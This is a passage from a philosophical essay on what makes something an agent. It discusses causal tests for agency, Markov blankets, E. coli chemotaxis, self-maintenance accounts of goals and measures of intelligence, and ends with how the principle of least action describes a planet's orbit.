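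McGregor and colleagues see their result as a challenge to any attempt to distinguish agents from other systems by behaviour alone, including that of Orseau and colleagues. The challenge succeeds if a system counts as an agent whenever its behaviour fits some goal. But Orseau and colleagues can give a low weight to a goal like the twitching robot's, because its description is as long as a record of the behaviour and so predicts no better than a device description.

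McGregor and colleagues accept that they have no way to say which interpretations are better or more natural, and call this a "crucial missing component". They also leave open whether a true agent must do more than behave like one. So we can check consistency without penalizing complexity, but then almost everything passes. To exclude the stone, we have to decide what counts as a simple goal.

If we judge by prediction, an explosion is probably a device rather than an agent, because the rule for how burning spreads is about as short as any goal we could assign to the explosion and predicts it more accurately. But if a system only needs some consistent interpretation as an agent, an explosion passes as easily as everything else does.

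## Can a causal test find agents, and who chooses the variables?

A system's behaviour can fit a goal by accident. We can test for this by changing what the behaviour leads to and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this idea to propose a definition of an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

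### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues imagine a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the ground is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and slips the opposite way the other 25%. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and otherwise in the left-hand one.

A causal graph is a diagram of what affects what. Here, one arrow runs from the mouse's choice to its position, and another runs from its position to whether it gets the cheese. An intervention is a change that an experimenter makes to one part of the graph, such as picking the mouse up and putting it in the left-hand square.

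For each ordinary variable, Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable that determines how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the mouse's position is how slippery the ice is, and the mechanism for its choice is the rule it follows. If we pick the mouse up once, we change its position but not the ice. If we change the ice and leave it changed for many rounds, the mouse has a chance to learn about it.

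Let p be the chance that the mouse goes where it chose to go and q the chance that the cheese is on the right. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

The second part covers the rounds in which the mouse slips left and happens to find the cheese there.

| p | q | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance if it chooses left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
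| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |

In the last row, the cheese is still usually on the right, but the ice now sends the mouse the wrong way three times out of four. A mouse that has learned this will set off to the left to slide right, while a mouse with a fixed habit of going right will carry on as before.

Two further interventions show what the mouse wants. First, we hand out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse goes. The mouse no longer has a reason to adjust to the ice, so it valued its position only as a way of getting cheese. Then we restore the link between position and cheese, but move the mouse by conveyor belt instead of letting it choose where to go. If the mouse then ignores changes in where the cheese is, it was adapting because of the effects its choice would have.

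### Why a stone fails

Suppose a stone is exactly the right size to block a pipe. A test based only on performance might count it as an agent that wants to stop the water, because it works as well as any plug. But if the pipe were wider, the stone would stay the same size and the water would run past it, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. They think Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices could get this case wrong, because it considers only what a system actually does.

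The conveyor belt is important too. Suppose instead that a stream carries stones of many sizes into the pipe until one gets stuck. In a wider pipe, a larger stone would get stuck, so the size of the blockage adapts to the pipe. But if the water could escape through a second pipe, so that the blockage made no difference to the flow, stones would get stuck in the same way. The size of the blockage therefore isn't adapting in order to stop the water.

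Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies agents correctly under certain assumptions. One is that every agent always responds to an intervention in the best way, which real mice don't do. Another is that the experimenter can make the necessary changes in a way the agent can learn about. We can tell a person that the rules have changed. With an unfamiliar system, we may not know how to communicate the change or how long to wait for a response, so if the test finds no agent, that may only be because we ran it badly.

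### Who does the adapting?

If someone replaced a room's heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold, making the room colder. By this test the thermostat is not an agent, because it doesn't adapt to the change. However, if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have built the thermostat to turn it on when the room was hot. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

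They say the same about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Once training ends, the program's policy usually stays fixed, so it won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects. Training it again in the new conditions would produce a different policy, so the training process is an agent even though the finished program generally isn't.

Natural selection seems to pass the test as well. When soot darkened the trees in industrial England, pale peppered moths became easier for birds to see, and over many generations most of the moths in those areas were dark, though no individual moth had to change colour. If birds had hunted by smell, colour would not have affected which moths they caught, and soot would not have given dark moths this advantage. So the population adapted its colour because of how colour affected survival, much as the mouse adapted its choice.

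I think calling a population of moths an agent stretches the word, but Kenton and colleagues have a good reason to include the creation process. They observe that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. We have to mention a thermostat's designers to explain why it is good at keeping rooms warm, but that doesn't tell us whether the thermostat has goals of its own. Including the creation process would also let the stone pass the test, since a plumber who had cut it to fit would have cut a larger one for a wider pipe.

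### From yes or no to a degree

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a number. They ask how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. For a single choice between n options, the score is

average of ln(predicted probability of the option chosen) − ln(1/n)

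The prediction comes from a model of an agent that pursues the goal with whatever level of competence best fits the behaviour, so even a clumsy agent can get a positive score.

In their example, a mouse can smell whether cheese is to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best model also gives that move a probability of 80%, so the first part of the formula is −0.50. Subtracting the value for random guessing, ln(1/2) or −0.69, gives the mouse a score of 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and one that moved at random would score 0.

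A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success. They mention that one could give it a negative score instead. The maximum score rises with the number of choices, so a high score may partly reflect a long task.

Their measure is zero for any goal that a system can't affect. But it is again based on what a system does, so it gives less protection against accidents. For example, if we treat the stone's size as a choice between blocking the pipe and not blocking it, the stone always blocks it and would get the full 0.69 for the goal of stopping the water.

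In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) return to mechanism variables. Because the empty goal would make everything an agent, they call something a non-trivial agent only if its rule for choosing differs in at least two situations. This excludes the stone in the pipe. It doesn't exclude the stream, because the size of the blockage varies with the pipe and the empty goal permits that variation too.

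Kenton and colleagues also study whether several agents can form a larger one. In an actor-critic program, the critic predicts how much reward each action will earn, and the actor picks an action that the critic rates highly. Their procedure identifies both parts as agents, a critic that aims to predict accurately and an actor that aims for high ratings. The program as a whole seems to aim for the reward itself, although neither agent does.

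According to Jørgensen and colleagues, we can describe the program as one agent that seeks reward because this simpler model is a faithful abstraction of the detailed one. Roughly, an abstraction is faithful if changing the detailed model and then simplifying it gives the same result as simplifying first and then making the corresponding change. They also use abstraction to measure how far different voting systems turn a group of voters into a single agent.

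Their review of earlier work lists several other attempts since 2024 to define individual agents with causal or decision-theoretic tools, none of which has settled the matter. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, says that agency comes in degrees and treats a mathematical definition of goals and beliefs as still to come.

### Four choices behind every verdict

Kenton and colleagues admit that their results depend on which variables we include. In their example, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, which somebody then builds. If we include the blueprint, the thermometer and whether its readings are correct, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. If we leave out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If we instead leave out whether the readings are correct, the goal becomes having a certain kind of thermometer.

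Abel and colleagues require an agent to have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have goals and adapt. They find that each of these four properties depends on a similar choice.

For the boundary, they borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. We might count the stick as part of the person if they are feeling their way with it, but as part of their surroundings if they are examining it. Similarly, we could draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network or only the last few layers, and that choice could change the best policy for the "agent".

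To decide whether a system is the source of its actions, we have to choose the causal variables. Abel and colleagues think that when a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, the fall is better attributed to the ball and its operator than to the wall, whereas a bird's wingbeats come from the bird. But if our variables left out both the ball and the operator, we could attribute the fall only to the wall.

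We need a principle for separating meaningful goals from meaningless ones. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees behaves exactly as if that were its goal. If we reject this goal because it doesn't help us understand the thermostat, we have chosen usefulness as our principle.

Finally, we have to decide which changes in behaviour count as adapting. Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. So a bacterium that always follows the same rule could count as adaptive or not, depending on which changes we count.

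### Are all frames equally good?

Some frames are better than others, even for velocity, though Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary. A ball that rolls straight across the ground seems to curve when seen from a spinning merry-go-round, though nothing is pushing it sideways. To explain the curve from there, we have to add forces that don't come from any object. This is a reason to prefer a frame that isn't spinning, and it doesn't depend on human interests.

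Some of the disagreements between frames about agency are also less serious than they look. "A thermostat is not an agent" and "a thermostat with its designers is an agent" can both be true because they describe different systems. People who disagree about whether the bacterium adapts are using different meanings of "adapt", and they should agree once we define it as a change of rule. In the thermometer example, we find a decision and a goal each time, and adding or removing variables only changes where we find them. If we left out everything the blueprint affects, we would find no agent, but only because we had omitted the variables needed to detect one.

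The causal test also helps with goals, though they are more difficult. The broken thermostat sets the temperature to 20 degrees regardless of the consequences, so we can reject its supposed goal without asking whether that goal is useful to us.

Most of the advice that Kenton and colleagues give on choosing variables doesn't appeal to our interests. They recommend variables that we know how to measure and change. The values of each variable should cover every possibility without overlapping, and no value of one variable should logically rule out a value of another. An alien scientist could follow the same advice. But Kenton and colleagues also recommend variables for the things "we are concerned with", and that choice does depend on our interests.

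Faithful abstraction is a more promising standard, because whether a simple model gives the same results as a detailed one doesn't depend on the observer. It can rule out bad frames but may leave more than one. For example, the actor-critic program can be faithfully described as either one agent or two. We would still have to choose between these descriptions for a given purpose. Abel and colleagues suggest, as Dennett does, choosing by how well each frame helps us predict or explain, but different observers may want to predict different things and so choose different frames.

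The causal test can also miscount agents. If a person and a robot helper share exactly the same goal, Kenton and colleagues' procedure treats them as a single agent. The researchers consider this a mistake and hope later work will correct it. So even with the variables fixed, we may need another way to tell where one agent ends and another begins.

### Markov blankets

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed a statistical way to find such boundaries. Under his free energy principle, anything that keeps itself going can be described as acting and perceiving to minimise surprise, which roughly means staying in its normal states. This description requires a boundary between the system and everything else, which Friston defines using a Markov blanket.

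A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens off the inside of a system from the outside. Once we know the state of the blanket, knowing about the outside tells us nothing more about the inside:

P(inside, outside | blanket) = P(inside | blanket) × P(outside | blanket)

For example, suppose heat can enter or leave a sealed room only through its walls. If we know how warm the walls have been all day, the weather report won't help us guess the room's temperature. The walls are the blanket here, and for a living cell it would be something like the membrane. Friston divides the blanket into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside.

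This seems to give a boundary that doesn't depend on an observer, because the equation has no terms for goals or interests, and anyone with the same probabilities can check whether it holds.

The philosopher Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues object that Markov blankets belong to a model, not to the thing it describes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term to say which variables in a model we can ignore when predicting another. Bruineberg and colleagues accept this use, but they argue that treating the blanket as a physical boundary requires further assumptions that the mathematics doesn't supply.

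If we model each wall of the sealed room as ten layers of brick, the innermost layers alone can serve as the blanket, and so can the outermost. The statistics don't determine which of them is the edge of the room. We can also find a blanket around almost any collection of variables, such as one brick in the north wall and another in the south, though nobody would call those two bricks a system. The equation may be equally true for every observer, but somebody still has to choose which variables to apply it to.

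Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, report similar criticisms. One is that a system doesn't literally draw inferences just because we can describe it that way. Another is that many real boundaries are short-lived or let matter through constantly.

Boundaries also have to last through time. In the Game of Life, two gliders can collide and leave one glider behind. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, points out that if we look for boundaries separately at each moment, we can't say which of the original gliders has survived, if either has. He thinks Friston's blanket, as formulated at the time, had this problem. His solution is to look for patterns that extend through space and time, in which every part makes every other part more probable. For example, half a mouse is much rarer than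 a whole one, so if we find the front half, we can expect to find the rest.

Biehl acknowledges that soap bubbles also have this property. A bubble has an obvious candidate for a Markov blanket, since the air inside and the air outside affect each other through the film. It also returns to a round shape after a gentle puff of air. If a boundary that maintains itself for a while were enough for agency, bubbles would be agents. Biehl avoids this by calling a bubble an entity but not an agent, because an agent must also act, perceive and pursue goals, but he doesn't define what it is to pursue a goal.

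The causal test gives a reason to exclude the bubble. Suppose a needle popped any bubble that became perfectly round. Bubbles would still become round, however many we popped, because surface tension pulls on the film in the same way whether or not the needle is there.

### Leaving out the causes

The physicist Carlo Rovelli thinks a choice of description is part of what agency is. Compressing a gas heats it, whether a person pushes a piston or the wind drives air down a mountainside. In *Agency in Physics*, Rovelli (2020) says the person and the wind both count as agents in an account of the gas, because the account leaves out whatever made them act. Likewise, a meteorite is an agent if we are describing the Moon's surface and don't care where it came from.

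Rovelli distinguishes this broad sense from several narrower ones. A computer that controls a door is an internal agent, because we could work out the process that makes it open the door. A man who decides whether to open it is an independent agent, because the process inside him is too complex for us to reconstruct. Independent agency therefore depends on what observers can work out, though the observers need not be human.

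Rovelli also shows how little physics the idea requires. In his model, a hot object occasionally passes a little heat to one of several parts of a colder object. If there are eight parts, the hot object "chooses" one of eight possible futures and so produces log₂ 8, or 3, bits of information. Entropy has to increase by at least the equivalent of those bits, so the object can't produce any information this way unless it is hotter than its surroundings. Rovelli calls this an example of agency, but the object would pass on its heat in the same way whatever effect the heat had.

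Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, consider his account too weak because it counts anything that interacts as an agent. They require an agent to organise information about its surroundings into a model and use it in later interactions. They accept that whether something is an agent still depends on how we divide things up. An atom could qualify if we treat it as a collection of particles, but not as a single thing without parts. Both an ant and its anthill can be agents, depending on which we are looking at.

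Rovelli is right that we leave out some causes whenever we speak of an agent in his broad sense. The experimenter who changes the ice is such an agent, since the causal graph doesn't include the experimenter's reasons. But the graph does include what makes the mouse change its rule, and we count the mouse as an agent because of that link. Leaving out causes can't explain the difference between the mouse and the meteorite, because we can leave out the causes of anything.

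An explosion fails the causal test because it burns any fuel it can reach in the same way, no matter what the burning leads to.

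## Is a bacterium an agent?

*E. coli* finds food by a fixed rule, so the causal test that excludes an explosion may exclude the bacterium too. Many biologists and philosophers still think a bacterium is an agent because, unlike an explosion, it keeps rebuilding itself.

### How *E. coli* finds food

*E. coli* swims by spinning several long filaments. When the motors at their bases all turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a run. When some motors switch to clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles. A run typically lasts about a second and a tumble about a tenth of a second.

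The cell is too short to learn much by comparing the concentration of food at its two ends, so it compares the present concentration with the concentration a few seconds ago. Receptors in its membrane bind chemicals such as the amino acid aspartate and control an enzyme called CheA. Active CheA adds phosphate to a small protein, CheY, which then makes the motors more likely to turn clockwise. When the receptors bind more aspartate, CheA becomes less active, less CheY carries phosphate, and the cell tends to keep running.

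Without another, slower process, the cell would take long runs wherever there was plenty of aspartate, even while swimming away from the richest part. While CheA is less active than usual, small clusters of atoms called methyl groups build up on the receptors. These groups make the receptors activate CheA more strongly, so its activity gradually returns to normal. The methyl groups therefore serve as a memory of recent aspartate concentrations.

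Suppose the concentration rises from 100 units to 110 and stays there. Tumbles become rarer almost at once, then return to their usual rate over the next ten or twenty seconds. A rise from 200 to 220 would have much the same effect, because the cell responds to proportional changes over a wide range of concentrations.

The usual name for this behaviour is chemotaxis. The review *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* points out that "taxis" means movement directed towards or away from something, and that "chemokinesis" is more accurate for a cell like *E. coli*, which only changes its speed or how often it turns.

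### A hundredth of a bit per second

A cell would need one bit of information per run to tell, before each turn, whether it was heading up or down a gradient. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, measured how much information cells get. They fixed cells to glass, changed the concentration of an attractant around them by 10%, and used fluorescent proteins to follow the activity of CheA. They also filmed free-swimming cells to measure the concentration changes a cell would normally encounter.

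In gradients that extend over millimetres or centimetres, the cells obtained on the order of 0.01 bits per second. At that rate, a cell needs about a hundred runs to collect one bit.

Mattingly and colleagues also worked out how fast any cell that swims in this way could climb a gradient with a given amount of information. For typical cells in their experiments, the limit is roughly

greatest climbing speed ÷ swimming speed ≈ 0.6 × √(bits per second)

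With 0.01 bits of information per second, a cell could climb a gradient at up to 6% of its swimming speed. In the steepest gradient tested, the concentration rose by about half over one millimetre, and the cells obtained about 0.035 bits per second. Their limit was therefore about 11% of their swimming speed, or 2.5 micrometres per second, and they climbed at about 1.7 micrometres per second. Across all the gradients, they climbed at about 66% of the maximum speed possible with the information they obtained.

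*E. coli* is much worse at collecting information than at using it. Food molecules reach its receptors at irregular intervals, so even a perfect detector would measure their concentration with a slight error. In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2025) found that in shallow gradients the cells obtain only about a hundredth of the information available from the arriving molecules, because of noise in their own signalling. Biologists had widely believed that bacteria came close to the physical limit (see also the *Nature Physics* comment *Bacteria may not be good at chemotaxis*, 2026). Whether *E. coli* is good at finding food depends on whether we compare it with the best a cell could do with all the information reaching its receptors, or with only the information *E. coli* obtains.

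### Three tests

*E. coli* has plasticity, because it can move toward food from anywhere in a gradient, and persistence, because it soon heads toward the food again if a current turns it round. But an explosion has both properties too, so a better test is whether the bacterium can change its method when an obstacle blocks the usual one. *E. coli* doesn't change how it swims. If we put food behind a filter that lets chemicals through but not cells, the bacteria would gather at the filter, much as iron filings press against a card held between them and a magnet, and only random tumbles would carry some of them round the edge. But *E. coli* does change its digestion, as yeast does, by making enzymes for lactose when it runs out of glucose.

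Attributing goals to the cell helps little in predicting how it swims. "It wants food" and "it tumbles less when the concentration has risen" both predict that it will drift up a gradient of aspartate. In 2021, Mattingly and colleagues used α-methyl-aspartate, a close relative of aspartate that attracts *E. coli* although the cell can't feed on it. We can predict from the tumbling rule that the cell will climb this gradient too, but to predict it from the goal, we have to add that the cell mistakes the chemical for food.

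An observer also has to watch a single cell for a long time to tell whether it is responding to food at all. If the cell obtains 0.01 bits per second about a gradient, its movements provide, on average, at most 0.01 bits per second of evidence that it is responding rather than swimming at random. Raising the odds that it is responding by a factor of a hundred takes about 6.6 bits, so the observer would have to watch for at least eleven minutes. By comparison, the triangle that moved towards a red balloon looked like an agent after only ten steps.

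The goal becomes more useful when we try to predict more than swimming. *E. coli* has over 4,000 genes, and nobody could briefly list how it responds to heat, starvation or a shortage of iron. "It will do something that helps it survive and grow" is short and often right. Yet even the purpose of swimming is not fully clear. *Response of Escherichia coli chemotaxis pathway to pyrimidine deoxyribonucleosides* (Shah, Xu and Sourjik, 2025) reports that the cells also respond to certain building blocks of DNA, and notes that biologists still don't know the full range of chemicals *E. coli* can detect in this way.

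The causal test is whether the bacterium would behave differently if its behaviour had different effects. *E. coli* swims towards α-methyl-aspartate even though this brings it no food. Glycerol is a partial exception. Blocking the cell's use of glycerol removes the attraction, because the cell also monitors its own energy supply. But the rule for tumbling stays the same, so if runs and tumbles swapped their effects, the cell would not learn to tumble when conditions improved.

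A lineage of bacteria can change its rules. When *E. coli* enters a mammal's gut, its surroundings first become warm and later run short of oxygen. In 2008, Ilias Tagkopoulos, Yir-Chung Liu and Saeed Tavazoie reported that warmth alone makes the cells turn down genes they need to use oxygen. The researchers then raised bacteria for generations in conditions where warmth no longer predicted a lack of oxygen, and the response weakened. As with the peppered moths, selection made the change without any individual learning.

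| What changes | Roughly how long it takes | What makes the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| How soon the cell tumbles | Less than a second | The cell |
| How sensitive its receptors are | About ten seconds | The cell |
| Which sugar it digests | Tens of minutes | The cell |
| Which chemicals attract it, and the rule for tumbling | Many generations | Selection |

By the causal test, then, the lineage is a better candidate for an agent than the cell. Several biological accounts differ because they are based on how a cell stays alive rather than on what it can learn.

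### Goals from self-maintenance

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) propose three conditions for agency. An agent must be an individual distinct from its surroundings, be the source of its interaction with them, and regulate that interaction according to a norm, a standard it can fail to meet.

*E. coli* is an individual because it makes the membrane that encloses it. It is the source of its swimming because it uses its own energy to turn its motors, whereas a cell drifting in a current isn't doing anything. The norm is harder to justify because standards usually come from people, as a thermostat's setting does.

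Barandiaran and colleagues try to derive the norm from self-maintenance. A cell's chemistry produces enzymes and a membrane, which keep the chemistry going. Both decay, so the cell needs a steady supply of energy and materials to replace them. Which conditions sustain the cell and which destroy it does not depend on an observer. If the cell regulates its interactions with its surroundings in ways that help it survive, survival is a goal of its own. By that standard, a starving cell makes a mistake when it swims towards α-methyl-aspartate, which it cannot use as food.

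This gives us a reason to exclude the explosion, which does nothing to renew its fuel. A candle flame is harder to exclude, because it helps to maintain the conditions it needs: its heat melts wax, turns the wax to vapour and draws in fresh air. But it doesn't change how it obtains wax when wax runs short, so it doesn't regulate anything. *A Matter of Time* classes Barandiaran and colleagues' account with those based on self-stabilisation, and objects that such accounts count too many things as agents, because a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all behave stably. That objection is stronger against definitions based on attractors alone than against an account that also requires individuality and regulation.

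A more serious problem is inferring what a cell ought to do from what it needs to continue. Rust needs oxygen and moisture to spread, but it doesn't fail at anything when the iron stays dry. Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, traces how enactivists came to derive value from self-maintenance and finds a problematic ambiguity in their definitions.

Some bacteria also act against their own survival. When certain viruses infect *E. coli*, cells of some strains kill themselves before the virus can multiply, which protects their neighbours. This is a failure if the norm is the cell's own survival, but a success if the norm is the survival of its relatives. We would still have to decide which norm to use even if we knew everything about how the cell maintains itself.

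### The organism or its parts?

In "Natural Agency" (2017), the philosopher Fermín Fulda rejects the assumption that agency requires cognition. If it did, bacteria would have to be either mere machines or thinkers, and he finds both implausible. He proposes that an agent is a system that responds to affordances, the opportunities and dangers its surroundings present. A sugar gradient is an opportunity for *E. coli* but makes no difference to a grain of sand. On this account, bacteria are agents, though they can't respond to reasons in the open-ended way that people can.

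Fulda's view fits the distinction between agency and intelligence, and we can apply it without finding beliefs inside a bacterium. But we can recognise a gradient as an opportunity only if we already know what is good for the bacterium, so he still needs an account of goals.

In *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* (2023), the philosopher Hugh Desmond argues that even a good account of goals might not be enough to define agency. He distinguishes what a whole organism does from what natural selection has shaped one of its parts to do. For example, when you run, your heart beats faster to keep your muscles supplied with oxygen, but you don't speed up your heart in the way that you run. Running and the faster heartbeat both serve a goal, so having a goal can't distinguish them.

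If a bacterium's behaviour depends only on what it senses, we can write

B = f(Γ)

where Γ stands for all its sensory inputs and B for what it does. If a computer could calculate f, we could replace it with a list of commands such as "if the concentration has risen, keep running". Selection could have produced all of these commands in advance, which Desmond calls pre-decision. Flexible behaviour makes no difference, since the list can include a command for each set of conditions. The bacterium would then cause its own behaviour no more than a robot lawnmower does.

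Desmond is right that goal-directedness doesn't show whether the whole or a part is acting. But we can explain where a rule came from without denying that the organism follows it. Selection probably gave people a fear of heights, but a person who steps back from a cliff is still the one acting. To tell whether the whole organism is acting, we could instead ask how much of it affects the response. When *E. coli* responds to aspartate, the signal passes through a single chemical pathway, while its response to glycerol also depends on how well its metabolism is working. The glycerol response is therefore more plausibly something the whole cell does.

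Desmond proposes that an organism acts as an agent when selection has left a choice open, so that the organism's several goals don't settle what it should do and the organism itself breaks the tie. His example is *E. coli*. Some cells tumble more often than others as they swim, even when they are genetically identical and in the same conditions. But a pencil balanced on its point also breaks a tie when it falls to one side, so we would need a reason to regard the differences between cells as decisions rather than noise.

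### Acting on the future

*A Matter of Time* sets a higher threshold for agency. It separates four conditions that other accounts tend to run together.

- **Autonomy:** the system regenerates the structures that keep it going.
- **Goal-directedness:** it maintains itself in ways that favour its survival.
- **Agency:** it adjusts its dealings with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen.
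- **Open-endedness:** it can change what it measures, what it can do and the norms that define its survival.

The four are not a ladder that every system climbs in order, and a system can be autonomous or goal-directed without being an agent.

*E. coli* anticipates in a weak sense. A cell that has been swimming into richer water will probably find it richer still a moment later, because its runs are fairly straight. Mattingly and colleagues showed in 2025 that we can express the information a cell needs to climb a gradient as a measure of how well past signals predict the next ones. The cell's response to warmth anticipates a more distant event, the loss of oxygen. *A Matter of Time* requires the anticipation to come from the system's own organisation. The link between warmth and oxygen is part of the cell's organisation, but selection put it there, and the cell never experienced the events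 that made the link useful. Desmond's problem therefore applies here too, because it is unclear whether to attribute the anticipation to the cell or to selection.

In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) attribute agency to every organism but to no algorithm or machine that runs one. They argue that an organism must work out what is relevant among ambiguous and unfamiliar signs before it can apply any rule. In their view, organisms can do this because they manufacture themselves, while an algorithm can't because its rules already define the problems it can solve. But *E. coli* navigates with only five kinds of receptor, and natural selection determined what they detect. Like an algorithm, a single bacterium seems to face problems during its life that something else has defined.

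### Intelligence as efficient search

Even if a bacterium is an agent, it may not be very intelligent. In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) look for a definition of intelligence that doesn't start from the human case but still explains something. Following William James, they define intelligence as reaching a fixed goal by variable means, and they apply this definition to cells and tissues as well as animals. In newts, for example, eight to ten cells usually form the wall of a kidney tubule. When experimenters made the cells enormous, a single cell bent around itself and still left the usual channel through the middle.

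Pezzulo and Levin also compare systems by the scale of the goals they can pursue, which they call a cognitive light cone. A bacterium's goals are limited to the local concentration of sugar, while a person can try to stabilise food prices for the next century.

Chis-Ciure and Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, turn this broad notion of intelligence into a number:

K = log₁₀(cost of blind search ÷ cost of the organism's search)

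A system with a K of 0 does no better than chance, and each extra point means it is ten times more efficient. To calculate K, someone has to define a problem space, which consists of the possible states, the moves between them, the impossible moves, a way to rank outcomes, and how far ahead the system looks.

One of Chis-Ciure and Levin's examples is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that follows chemical gradients. Suppose it has to travel ten cell lengths, or 100 micrometres. Without a gradient, it wanders at random, with a diffusion coefficient, D, of 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute. Covering a distance L this way takes about L²/D, which is 250 minutes (15,000 seconds) if D is 40 and about 333 minutes (20,000 seconds) if D is 30. They estimate that an amoeba following a gradient needs about 100 seconds. That is 150 to 200 times faster than blind search, so its K is about 2.2 to 2.3.

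This result depends on several choices. Chis-Ciure and Levin point out that another common formula for random movement, L²/2D, would halve the ratio. The 100 seconds also seem too short. They say elsewhere that the amoeba extends a three-micrometre projection roughly every 15 seconds. Even if each projection moved the whole cell three micrometres closer, the journey would take 500 seconds, and the ratio would be only 30 to 40.

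The ratio also depends on the distance, because the time for blind search grows with the square of the distance, while the time for a directed journey grows only in proportion to it. If the same amoeba travelled twenty cell lengths, the ratio would double, although the amoeba would be no more intelligent. From the 2021 measurements, we can calculate that *E. coli* would take about 5,500 seconds to travel one millimetre by blind search and about 580 seconds by climbing the steepest gradient, which is about nine times faster. Over a centimetre of equally steep gradient, climbing would be about ninety times faster.

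The most important choice is which moves to count as impossible for the blind search. Chis-Ciure and Levin require it to obey the same constraints as the organism, and the explosion shows why. If a blind search could burn and unburn the 1,000 parcels of gas in a tank at random, it would take about 2^1000, or 10^301, steps to burn them all. The explosion takes 1,000 steps, so its K would be about 298. By their calculation, a flatworm that regrows its head in a toxic barium solution has a K of only about 21. If we rule out unburning, the blind search must also burn one parcel at every step, so it also takes 1,000 steps and the explosion's K is 0.

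Ruling out unburning is clearly sensible, but an amoeba obeys the laws of chemistry too. If we counted everything its chemistry prevents as a constraint, the blind searcher would have to behave exactly as the amoeba does, and the amoeba's K would also be 0. To give the amoeba a positive K, we have to treat some of its chemistry as a constraint and the rest as skill.

Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that observers define problem spaces and that K is only as good as its baseline. They rightly consider it an advantage that researchers have to state these choices openly, and none of the choices needs to mention a human trait. But we can't use K to find out whether a system has a goal, because we have to specify the goal before calculating K.

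### Does self-maintenance remove the observer?

Self-maintenance can at least give us a reason to attribute one goal to a system rather than another. We can test whether a system makes the parts that keep it going by stopping the process and seeing whether the parts decay. A biologist from another planet could do the same experiment and get the same result, so what a bacterium needs to continue doesn't depend on an observer. Calling that need a goal is a further step, but it is reasonable when the system also regulates its behaviour in ways that help meet the need.

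Allowing self-maintenance as the only source of goals is a problem because it excludes a machine that pursues some goal with great flexibility but relies on a mechanic for repairs, however well that machine passes the causal test. Barandiaran and colleagues say that their definition is not restricted to living organisms, and a machine that repaired itself and found its own energy could presumably meet it.

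Human goals give us some reason to doubt this restriction. Someone on hunger strike has a goal that conflicts with staying alive, and it is as much their own as the desire to eat. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) traces forms of autonomy from self-maintaining protocells, simple forerunners of cells, to human beings, and this account could leave room for such goals. But if a goal can belong to a person without serving that person's survival, we need another reason to deny that a machine that relies on a mechanic to maintain it can have goals of its own.

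Self-maintenance works better as one source of goals than as a requirement for having any. If we treat it as one source, we can count *E. coli* as an agent, though one with few goals and little ability to learn, without relying on how people judge minds. Requiring it would replace a human assumption with a biological one, supported only by evidence from organisms that share an evolutionary history on Earth.

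## Can a planet be an agent?

People who suggest that a planet might be an agent usually mean one with life and a climate that has stayed mild for billions of years. But physicists can describe even a lifeless planet's motion as if the planet had a goal.

### An orbit that seems to have a purpose

With Newton's law, we can work out a planet's path step by step. The Sun's gravity at the planet's present position determines how its velocity will change in the next moment, which gives us a new position, and so on. We can get the same path from the principle of stationary action, which deals with the whole journey at once. The action of a path is

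S = ∫ (kinetic energy − potential energy) dt

We fix where and when the journey starts and ends, and compare all the paths in between. The action is stationary on the real path, meaning that a slight change to the path makes almost no difference to the action.

Suppose someone throws a one-kilogram ball straight up and catches it two seconds later. If gravity accelerates it at 10 metres per second squared, it rises five metres, and the action of its flight is −33.3 joule-seconds. If it had followed a similar curve but risen 4.5 or 5.5 metres in the same time, the action would have been −33.0. If it had stayed in the thrower's hand, the action would have been 0. The ball moves as if it had considered every possible flight and picked the one with the least action.

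Describing a planet's orbit with the principle of least action adds no agency, because the principle and Newton's law can be derived from each other and give the same predictions. We choose the fixed endpoint that looks like the planet's destination, and any later point on the orbit would work just as well. If the Earth were aiming for its position next March, it would also be aiming for its position in April.

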